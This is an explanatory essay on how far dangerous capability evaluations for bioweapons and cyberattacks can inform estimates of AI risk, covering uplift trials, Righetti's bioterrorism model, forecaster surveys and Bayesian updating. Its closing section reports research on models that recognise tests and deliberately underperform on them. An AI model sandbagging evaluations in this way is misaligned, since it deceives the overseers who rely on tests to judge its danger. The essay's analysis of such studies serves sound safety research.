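# How much weight dangerous capability evaluations can bear in estimates of AI risk

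## What do capability evaluations measure, and what is a risk estimate?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests before they release a new model, and so do public bodies, notably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of the attention goes to the danger that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and the danger that it helps someone break into computer systems or does so on its own.

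A capability evaluation establishes a fact about a model, such as how many questions it answered correctly or how far it got into a simulated network. A risk estimate is a claim about the world, either a stated probability or an expected amount of harm over some period, such as deaths or dollars a year. Estimating risk from a test result requires information that no test of a model contains. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as a potential and excludes realised harm because that also depends on the user's intentions, where the model runs and how its output is filtered. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for hacking, treating capability scores as evidence but not as estimates of the probability of a real incident.

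Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than a hundred experts, that companies and governments partly rely on capability evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. In 2025, several developers put extra safeguards on new models, such as filters on users' questions and the models' answers, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It matters whether such tests track the danger, because an overly strict filter gets in the way of legitimate biologists, while a missing one may help a murderer. For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues name the step from demonstrated capability to risk estimate as the primary gap in the evidence.

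### Kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of capability evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for a model to work through. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of a test from the biosecurity group SecureBio. PhD-level virologists wrote its 322 questions about the practical know-how of a virology laboratory. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94% of domain experts at this sort of troubleshooting. A benchmark runs automatically, so a developer can repeat it on every new model. But it involves no physical laboratory work and no human user, so it also leaves out users who intend harm.

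Agent tasks come closer, because the model has to act. In a capture-the-flag exercise, it must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". That tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps. So AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a range with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computation, so it would probably have done better with more. However, the range was easier to attack than a defended network, because it had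 no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The ranges have since become harder and the models better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, which both OpenAI models got through in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 completed runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and roughly $50 of computing. It lists as caveats that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

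In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up on a promising answer, which a benchmark cannot do. Anthropic's exercises with Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, suggested that the model multiplies a researcher's effort but has no truly novel insights of its own. As Zhang points out, the results depend heavily on who the specialists are and what resources they have. A red team may find nothing simply because it lacked time or access.

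Uplift trials, which are experiments comparing people who have AI help with people who do not, come closest to an attacker's situation. "Uplift" is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI model compared with the tools they would otherwise use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a primary label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little experience of biology, to two groups that worked in a laboratory over 39 sessions. One group of 77 had AI models, and the other 76 people had only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the multi-stage work.

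A realistic trial like this one is expensive and takes months to organise, and the models it tests may be obsolete by the time the results appear. Developers therefore rely on benchmarks for routine use, even though benchmarks resemble an attack less than other evaluations do.

### What developers infer from the results

The same score can support different arguments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classifies these arguments in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it adds no unacceptable danger. The developer doesn't need a theory of how an attack would happen, but it only extends its earlier judgment to the new model and doesn't estimate the level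 of risk. This method also doesn't work for a model that outscores all its predecessors, which is the case people worry about.

In a bottleneck assessment, domain experts identify a step that most attempts at an attack fail to get past, and the developer tests whether the model would get someone past it. If novices fail for lack of hands-on laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model can give a novice that skill. Developers commonly assume the bottleneck is still in place as long as a novice with the model performs well below PhD level on the key tasks. This inference depends on the experts having chosen the right step. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats but could still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models that each fall short alone.

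The Forum adds threat simulation, which covers a long, continuous stretch of a threat scenario, often as an uplift trial. It rates simulation as the most direct widely available measure of risk. But the organisers of a trial give participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

### From a score to expected harm

The usual way to connect ability with harm is a multiplication:

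Expected harm per year = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm done by each success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its risk models on these three quantities, an approach it borrows from other hazardous industries. It splits N into the number of actors and the number of attempts each actor makes. It splits P into the probabilities of completing each step an attack requires, and multiplies them together.

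That second split shows why bottlenecks get so much attention. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, four of which succeed 90% of the time and one of which succeeds 1% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds in about 0.66% of attempts. If an AI model makes one of the easy steps certain, the success rate rises to 0.73%. If it instead raises the hard step from 1% to 10%, the success rate rises tenfold, to 6.6%. A benchmark on which the model does well may concern either kind of step, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

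Capability tests bear mainly on P. A benchmark can inform the probability of a single step, but only through judgement. Murray and colleagues, for example, ask experts how likely a step would be to succeed if an attacker had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. A cyber range covers several steps at once, but for only one kind of network. An uplift trial measures how much P changes for people like the participants, over the part of the attack it imitates. None of these tests measures N. Participants in a trial make an attempt because the researchers asked them to, so the trial provides no information about intent, the wish to cause a given harm by a given means. The tests also provide little information about H, because it depends on the target and on how well society responds.

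An example with invented numbers shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a perfect uplift trial finds that AI help raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The table applies that result to three kinds of attack.

| Attempts a year (N) | Harm per success (H) | Expected yearly harm without AI | Expected yearly harm with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (one in 20 years) | $1 billion | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
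| 1,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| 0.05 (one in 20 years) | $1 trillion | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |

The trial is enough to establish that expected harm triples in every row, provided N and H don't change. It doesn't establish the absolute size of the increase, which differs by a factor of a thousand between the first row and the last. A government willing to accept an extra $100 million of expected harm a year would release the model in the first two cases and withhold it in the third.

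The proviso about N and H matters because easier attacks may attract people who would otherwise not have tried. If AI help also raised attempts in the first row from one every twenty years to one every five, expected harm would rise twelvefold, from $0.5 million to $6 million, rather than the threefold inferred from the trial. A more capable attacker may also pick a bigger target. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider such effects on each term, but acknowledge that their model does not capture the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try. The Frontier Model Forum mentions combining uplift data with the number of potential actors and their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals, as Luca Righetti has done for bioterrorism, but adds that no method is generally accepted.

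### The two positions

Hardly anyone in this dispute rejects the multiplication. They disagree about which term deserves the attention.

Capability-centric assessment starts from what the model can do. The argument for it is that capability is what a new model changes, and that a developer can measure it under controlled conditions before anyone gets hurt. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls evaluations "an imperfect measure" of real-world impact, but treats the speed of change as a sign that tangible risks are growing. There is no comparable series for malicious intent. The historical record is a poor substitute because attacks used to be harder, and some people who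 wanted to cause mass harm presumably never tried because they expected to fail. On this view a measured P is the best empirical basis available for a risk estimate, because data on real attacks will exist only after the attacks have happened.

Actor-centric assessment starts from who might attack and why. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states the premise that a capability is value-neutral and becomes risky only through an actor's intentions and actions. If very few people want to cause a given harm by a given means, and most of them lack the money, materials or organisation to do it, a large gain in one skill may change little. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pictures each actor on a ladder below a gate, the point at which a particular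 harm becomes feasible for that actor. An AI model adds rungs to the ladder. Those rungs may be all a state programme needs to reach the gate, but a novice with the same model still has no laboratory. A test score therefore has no definite meaning for risk until someone specifies the actor, and developers often do not. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' safety policies in April 2026 and found that three, from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, described no particular attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks.

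Much of the disagreement is about whether N, the number of people who attempt mass harm, stays constant as P rises. If N depends on grievance and ideology and hardly at all on difficulty, the long record of rare attempts remains a good guide and should keep risk estimates down even when models score very high on the tests. But if attempts have been rare because mass harm is difficult, the record stops being a good guide at about the time models become capable enough to make it easier.

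## How far does a capability result move a modelled risk figure?

Few researchers have tried to estimate a number of deaths from a biology test result. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, does so in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) for one narrow threat, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so his totals are closer to a lower bound on biological risk than to an estimate of all of it. His model is simple enough for anyone to redo the calculation and see how much of the answer comes from the test.

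### Six parameters

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus, about as complex as influenza, in a working laboratory. O is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, where trying means at least a month of serious effort. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. In the formula N × P × H, A and R give the number of attempts (N), L, O and E give the probability of success (P), and D is the harm (H).

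The table shows his central values for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and other people who could afford the equipment. The value before each arrow is the baseline, and the value after it is for a scenario with much more helpful AI.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
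|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: success outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

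The evidence for A is good. Righetti starts from US degree statistics, discounts older graduates whose skills have aged, removes people who couldn't pay for the equipment, and scales the result up to the whole world. STEM graduates outnumber biology PhDs by more than a hundred to one, so it matters a lot whether AI helps the graduates.

The estimate of L is much less certain. When Righetti wrote, he knew of no public study of how well novices do at this kind of laboratory work (Hong and colleagues had not yet published their trial). Some experts told him that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialism, while others said that most novices could manage with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. A larger survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhDs. As a check, he also used error rates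 from other technical work, such as surgery, and got 0.02% and 13%. He settled on 1% and 20%.

Those percentages allow for people giving up. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in at least a month, about 32% would last three months, 8% a year and 4% two years. In the survey, experts expected little success from short efforts, so about 85% of the predicted successes among STEM graduates come from people who keep going for at least six months. AI that helped only this persistent group would add few capable attackers. To raise the overall rate much, it would have to help people who would otherwise quit after three to six months to succeed.

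For O, Righetti uses an odd mix of comparisons. In one database, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained it. Only 2 of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the target, while 18 of 23 large heists succeeded. His summary table labels the row for O as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", and gives 67%, 33% and 33%. But the model uses the figures as success rates, and his fuller table gives them as 65%, 26% and 26%. If they were failure rates, the AI scenario would produce an annual probability of about 2.4%, more than double the one he reports.

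E is based largely on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds most of the detail as too sensitive to publish. D is based on data from natural pandemics, which is plentiful, but nobody knows how well natural pandemics represent a deliberate one.

### The intent figures

Nobody has good data on R. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a news article, points out that American universities award almost 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them in an attack.

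Righetti tries to bound the rate by comparing it with other rare violence, including presidential assassination plots, mass shootings, serial killings and deliberate plane crashes by pilots. From case studies of past terrorists, he judges that about two STEM graduates in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they had been able to. He treats the survey only as an upper bound because some answers seemed unreasonably high to him. He gives PhDs the highest rate, partly because they know such a weapon is possible and partly because people who expect to succeed have more reason to try.

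His rates are high compared with the record. If they apply to everyone in each group, they imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. STEM graduates would account for 0.6 a year, or 18 in 30 years, but he counts only two. Rates above the record may be justified, because foiled or abandoned plots may never reach a database. Some experts told him that the true number of people in the US who set out to use the poison ricin is more than 30 times the public figure.

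However, in the appendix to the same report, Righetti concludes that a given person has only a 1-in-a-billion chance of making a serious attempt in a year (0.001 per million), with a 90% interval from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million. The main table's 0.03 per million for STEM graduates is 30 times higher and falls outside that interval. An error may explain part of the gap. The main text gives the rate of assassination plots against US presidents as 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix uses the same 32 plots but derives one per 400 million, which is correct for some 175 million adults over nearly 80 years.

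### The hypothetical result and the output

Righetti imagines a trial in which 100 STEM graduates have three months and $100,000 to make a virus about as complex as influenza. One group uses the best AI models of early 2026 with their refusals removed. The other has the internet and roughly 2023-level AI. He supposes that the newer models raise the success rate from 1% to 11%.

His scenario also includes a second result, in which a panel of judges gives an average score of 7 out of 9 to attack plans that STEM graduates write with AI help. (In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.) This result doesn't change any number in the model, so O stays at 26%. Righetti reasons that the people AI makes capable would be less talented than the few who manage without it, and so worse at the practical side, but that help with planning would roughly make up for this.

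Righetti picks the new parameter values himself, whereas Murray and colleagues ask panels of experts. He then asks six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) to work through the model and give their own values. The table shows both sets of results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
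| Annual probability of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths a year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year before any safeguards, using a figure of $8.75 million per life from US government guidance. In another scenario, where AI also helps find more dangerous viruses, the toll rises to 52,000 deaths a year.

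Righetti calls these figures expected deaths, but his 2,000 is the median of his simulations, and a few very large epidemics raise the average well above that. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, a skewed shape he assumes for many of his inputs, the interval implies an average about four times the median. A government comparing expected harm with the cost of a safeguard needs the average, so the headline figures probably understate the expected deaths in his model.

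### How much of the rise comes from the trial?

The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the probability of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. The baseline figures for each group help explain the difference. If 20% of the 150,000 biology PhDs succeed in the laboratory and 65% of those succeed outside it, 19,500 are capable. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make one attack about every 170 years. A fifth of attacks become epidemics, so the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.12%. The same steps for STEM graduates give 52,000 capable people but a probability of only 0.03%, because they are much less likely to try. PhDs therefore account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, though they are less than a thousandth of the people in the model.

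The next table changes the inputs one step at a time. Its figures are rounded recalculations from Righetti's central values, not results he published. The totals are close to his simulated ones (0.16% against his 0.15% at baseline, and 1.13% against his 1.05% with AI).

| Annual probability of an epidemic | Baseline | STEM graduates' laboratory success rises | Everyone's laboratory success rises | Intent also doubles among non-PhDs |
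|---|---|---|---|---|
| From biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| From STEM graduates | 0.03% | 0.34% | 0.34% | 0.69% |
| From others | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 0.47% | 0.68% | 1.13% |

The imagined trial accounts only for the increase from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions. He doubles the success rate of PhDs, because an AI that can teach a STEM graduate would probably help a PhD too, and raises that of other people tenfold. With intent held fixed, these changes bring the probability to about 0.68%, a little over four times the baseline.

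He then doubles the assumed intent among non-PhDs, reasoning that more people would try if they knew AI made success more likely. That raises the total to about 1.1%. The trial accounts for about a third of the whole rise of nearly one percentage point, the assumptions about other groups' skill for a fifth, and the assumption about intent for almost half.

The split depends on the order of the steps, though. Doubling intent first, with everyone's skills still at baseline, would add only 0.04 points. It adds more at the later stage because over a million people are capable by then. An analyst who starts from capability and one who starts from actors could reasonably attribute that portion of the rise to different factors.

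Righetti's doubling of intent among non-PhDs is a guess, and the probability is sensitive to it. If intent rose tenfold instead, the probability would reach 4.7%. If intent didn't change, the probability would go back to 0.68%. The imagined trial, like any uplift trial, provides no evidence about which of these assumptions is right.

The starting level of intent matters too. If the appendix is right that STEM graduates and others make 0.001 attempts per million people a year, and PhDs stay at 0.3, the trial result on its own raises the annual probability from 0.12% to 0.13%. Under the main table's intent figures, the same tenfold rise in novices' success triples the risk. The effect is much smaller here because nearly all the risk comes from PhDs, whom the trial did not test.

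Feeding the trial's 10 points straight into L is also a problem, because the trial measures people who work at the task for three months, and Righetti estimates that only 32% of would-be attackers last that long. If only those 32% gained 10 points, the success rate among STEM graduates would rise to about 4%, not 11%, and the annual probability would rise to 0.26% instead of 0.47%. These lower figures are probably too low, since people who kept going for longer might gain more than 10 points, and quick early progress might stop others from giving up. But the difference is big enough that going from the trial result to a value for L needs its own argument.

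### Why the intervals are so wide

Righetti attributes the width of his baseline intervals to intent among biology PhDs and the severity of the worst epidemics. His inputs support this. The 90% intervals for these two inputs each span a factor of 100, from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million for PhDs' intent and from 100,000 to 10 million for deaths in an epidemic. The intervals for the number of PhDs and their laboratory success each span a factor of ten, and the other two are narrower. If the six inputs are independent, intent and severity account for about three-quarters of the spread in deaths from attacks by PhDs, measured on a logarithmic scale (again a recalculation).

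The laboratory trial result shifts the middle of the interval for the annual probability, but a better trial would hardly narrow the interval. The AI scenario takes the trial result as given, yet the top of its interval is 85 times the bottom, compared with 70 times at baseline.

The overlap between the baseline and AI intervals, from 0.15% to 1.4%, does not mean that the AI might make no difference, because both calculations use the same uncertain values for intent and severity. If Righetti has put intent ten times too high in every group, the error affects both figures equally and the ratio between them stays the same. The model's estimate of how many times the risk grows is therefore more reliable than its estimate of how large the risk is. Even the ratio depends on how intent compares between groups, as the appendix's figures show.

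Righetti also varies inputs one at a time. If laboratory success among STEM graduates rises to 10%, the modelled toll stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If their intent instead rises to one attempt per million, over 30 times his estimate, the toll stays below 33,000. With both changes, it exceeds 100,000.

### What the reviewers changed

The reviewers each spent about five hours on the exercise in spring 2025. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed, but they all read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning before giving their own. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them, so the similar baselines are weaker support than they look.

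They disagreed with him more about the effect of AI. The median expert expected the number of capable people to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold, and the annual probability to rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. One reviewer considered raising the figure for intent but decided that was "too speculative", and two others made the same point. Another did not believe that an AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems. One reviewer expected a stronger effect than the others did. For several parameters, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, so at least one of those ranges must miss the true value.

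### Asking for the risk directly

A survey can skip the multiplication and ask people how a test result would change their estimate of the risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose fivefold, to 1.5%, when they were asked to assume that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test.

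The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study also reports a median estimate of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% with both protections on AI models against misuse and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. The study's abstract gives the 0.4% soon after the 1.5%, so a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of safeguards in the virology-test scenario.

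These medians resemble Righetti's figures, but the two studies are not independent. He is an author of both, and he used survey answers to help set L and R. The studies also estimate the probabilities of different events. The survey's death threshold is ten times Righetti's, which should lower its probability, but the survey also includes causes other than lone attackers, which should raise it.

The experts gave a slightly higher risk estimate for the virology test (1.5%) than for the influenza scenario (1.25%). This is strange, because answering questions about laboratory problems falls far short of making a virus, which half of all non-experts can do in the influenza scenario. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of fast progress in AI generally. If so, their 1.5% includes dangers that have little to do with troubleshooting, and the rise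 is not the effect of that skill alone.

The condition has already been met. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast implies that the median expert should then have revised their risk estimate to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters as a whole did not. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, when o3's result was already public. Their median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidents included, was again 0.3%. The panel was different, with a larger share of superforecasters, and the definition also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion, so the survey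 doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But the unchanged median is hard to reconcile with the idea that passing the virology test multiplies the risk by five.

Parry and colleagues then told their panel the result of the trial by Hong and colleagues, and the median slipped to 0.2%. They also asked about imaginary repeats of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median would be 0.7%, and if half of novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The 20-point gain in skill roughly doubles these forecasters' risk estimate, whereas in Righetti's full scenario a gain of half that size multiplies the risk by seven. Some of the difference arises because novices' skill has no effect on accidents in professional laboratories, and because the trial covered only part of the work of making a virus.

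## How much should a positive or a negative result count?

Parry and colleagues' panel lowered its risk estimate slightly on hearing of a negative trial. Whether that revision was too large or too small depends on how often such a trial would come out negative even if the models did help. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

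Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not real. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the result looks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a red team that can get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, so neither success nor failure helps it tell which kind of model it tested.

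### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model materially helps novices with the laboratory work. It could run a benchmark that 95% of helpful models and 60% of unhelpful models pass, or an uplift trial that comes out positive for 80% of helpful models and 5% of unhelpful ones. These percentages are illustrative.

Righetti's central values give a total annual probability of an epidemic of 0.16% without the capability and 1.1% with it. Each entry in the last column of the table is the average of those two figures, weighted by the developer's belief that the model has the capability.

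| Result | Probability if the model helps | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model helps | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | – | – | – | 20% | 0.35% |
| Model passes the benchmark | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% | 0.43% |
| Model fails the benchmark | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 3% | 0.19% |
| Positive uplift trial | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% | 0.91% |
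| Negative uplift trial | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 5% | 0.21% |

Passing the benchmark multiplies the risk estimate by a little over 1.2, while a positive trial multiplies it by 2.6. No result could take the estimate above 1.1% or below 0.16%, because those are the values it would have if it were certain that the model had the dangerous capability or certain that it didn't. If the model's only effect were on how often STEM graduates succeed in the laboratory, the maximum would be 0.47%, and a positive trial would raise the estimate only to 0.41%.

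The starting belief matters as much as the test. A developer who started at 1% would end up at only 14% after the same positive trial. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates how strong a warning of a rare event must be. If 1% of people will go on to commit violence, a "high-risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time.

Running several weak tests helps more when they are independent. If five benchmarks like the one above were independent, passing all of them would raise the developer's belief from 20% to 71%. But a model that knows a lot of virology may pass all five for that reason, and then the last four results add very little.

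One objection is that nobody knows the percentages. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) assesses Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers chose not to report likelihood ratios because the numbers would be highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. Instead, they reported in words that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

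That is a good reason not to trust a figure like 28% to the nearest point. But anyone who finds a benchmark score alarming is already assuming that unhelpful models would seldom achieve it, and it is better to state that assumption. Kaur suggests a partial remedy called a positive control, in which the evaluator runs the same test on a model that definitely has the ability and counts how often the test detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models, but almost none publish the detection rate.

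### Why failures are harder to interpret

A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have failed because the evaluators prompted it badly, gave it too little computation or left out a tool it needed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether a model could do better than it did in their tests.

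Their main example comes from hacking. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, so the 5% had greatly understated what the model could do.

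In the worked example, this problem weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If weak prompting halves the share of helpful models that produce a positive trial, from 80% to 40%, a positive result still raises the probability that a model is helpful to 67%, instead of 80%. A negative result lowers it only to 14%, instead of 5%, so most of the reassurance is lost.

Computation has a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models far more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They rose by only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and a software engineering benchmark. On 71 capture-the-flag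 tasks, all ten models were still improving at the largest token budget. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed token limit may hide more ability with each generation.

Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from telling the models whether each answer was right. The extra tokens added 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Whether a test should include such feedback depends on how soon the attacker would get it in practice. A hacker often finds out within seconds whether an exploit worked, but a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that something has gone wrong. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR in which the method of testing changed the results on some agent tasks much more than a newer version of the model did.

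Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, evaluators only need to find more of a model's capabilities than an attacker would. Unlike ordinary users, evaluators can test a version without safety training or train the model further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states. A negative result should therefore count for more in Righetti's lone-attacker scenario than in an assessment of a state weapons programme. It loses much of that extra value if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because attackers can then experiment as freely as evaluators.

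### What a negative result has to assume

In a companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions that connect a failed test to safety:

- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm.
- The test task is a valid proxy, meaning a good stand-in, for the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full relevant ability.

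For a negative result, proxy validity means that nobody could do the dangerous task with the model's help unless the model could do the test task. Troubleshooting questions would fail this condition if an attacker could succeed by some route that needed little troubleshooting. For a positive result, proxy validity means that success on the test is enough for success at the dangerous task, or at least makes it much more likely. A set of questions can meet one condition and not the other, so evaluators have to argue for each separately.

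Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Developers could publish the assumptions with little effort. But Barnett and Thiergart also believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a regulator who followed their proposal strictly would stop most frontier development whatever the tests found.

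### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do badly because it recognises that it is in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would correctly pick out the evaluation about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89% (chance is 50%). Among each company's models, the newest did best.

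A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so watching for such mentions is not a reliable safeguard. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that, when AISI asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models with public weights all distinguish internally between evaluation and real use.

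A model that recognises a test may not cheat on it, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models went on to behave differently. The evidence on that is mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to hit a particular low score on a knowledge test. Models that were better at following instructions were also better at underperforming when told to, which shows that they can underperform deliberately but not that they would choose to. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found more deliberate underperformance when researchers used prompts that heightened models' awareness of being tested. On programming tasks, however, models stated in their reasoning that they would do badly and then wrote correct code. If that holds more widely, hacking tests may be less vulnerable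 to deliberate underperformance than question-and-answer tests in biology.

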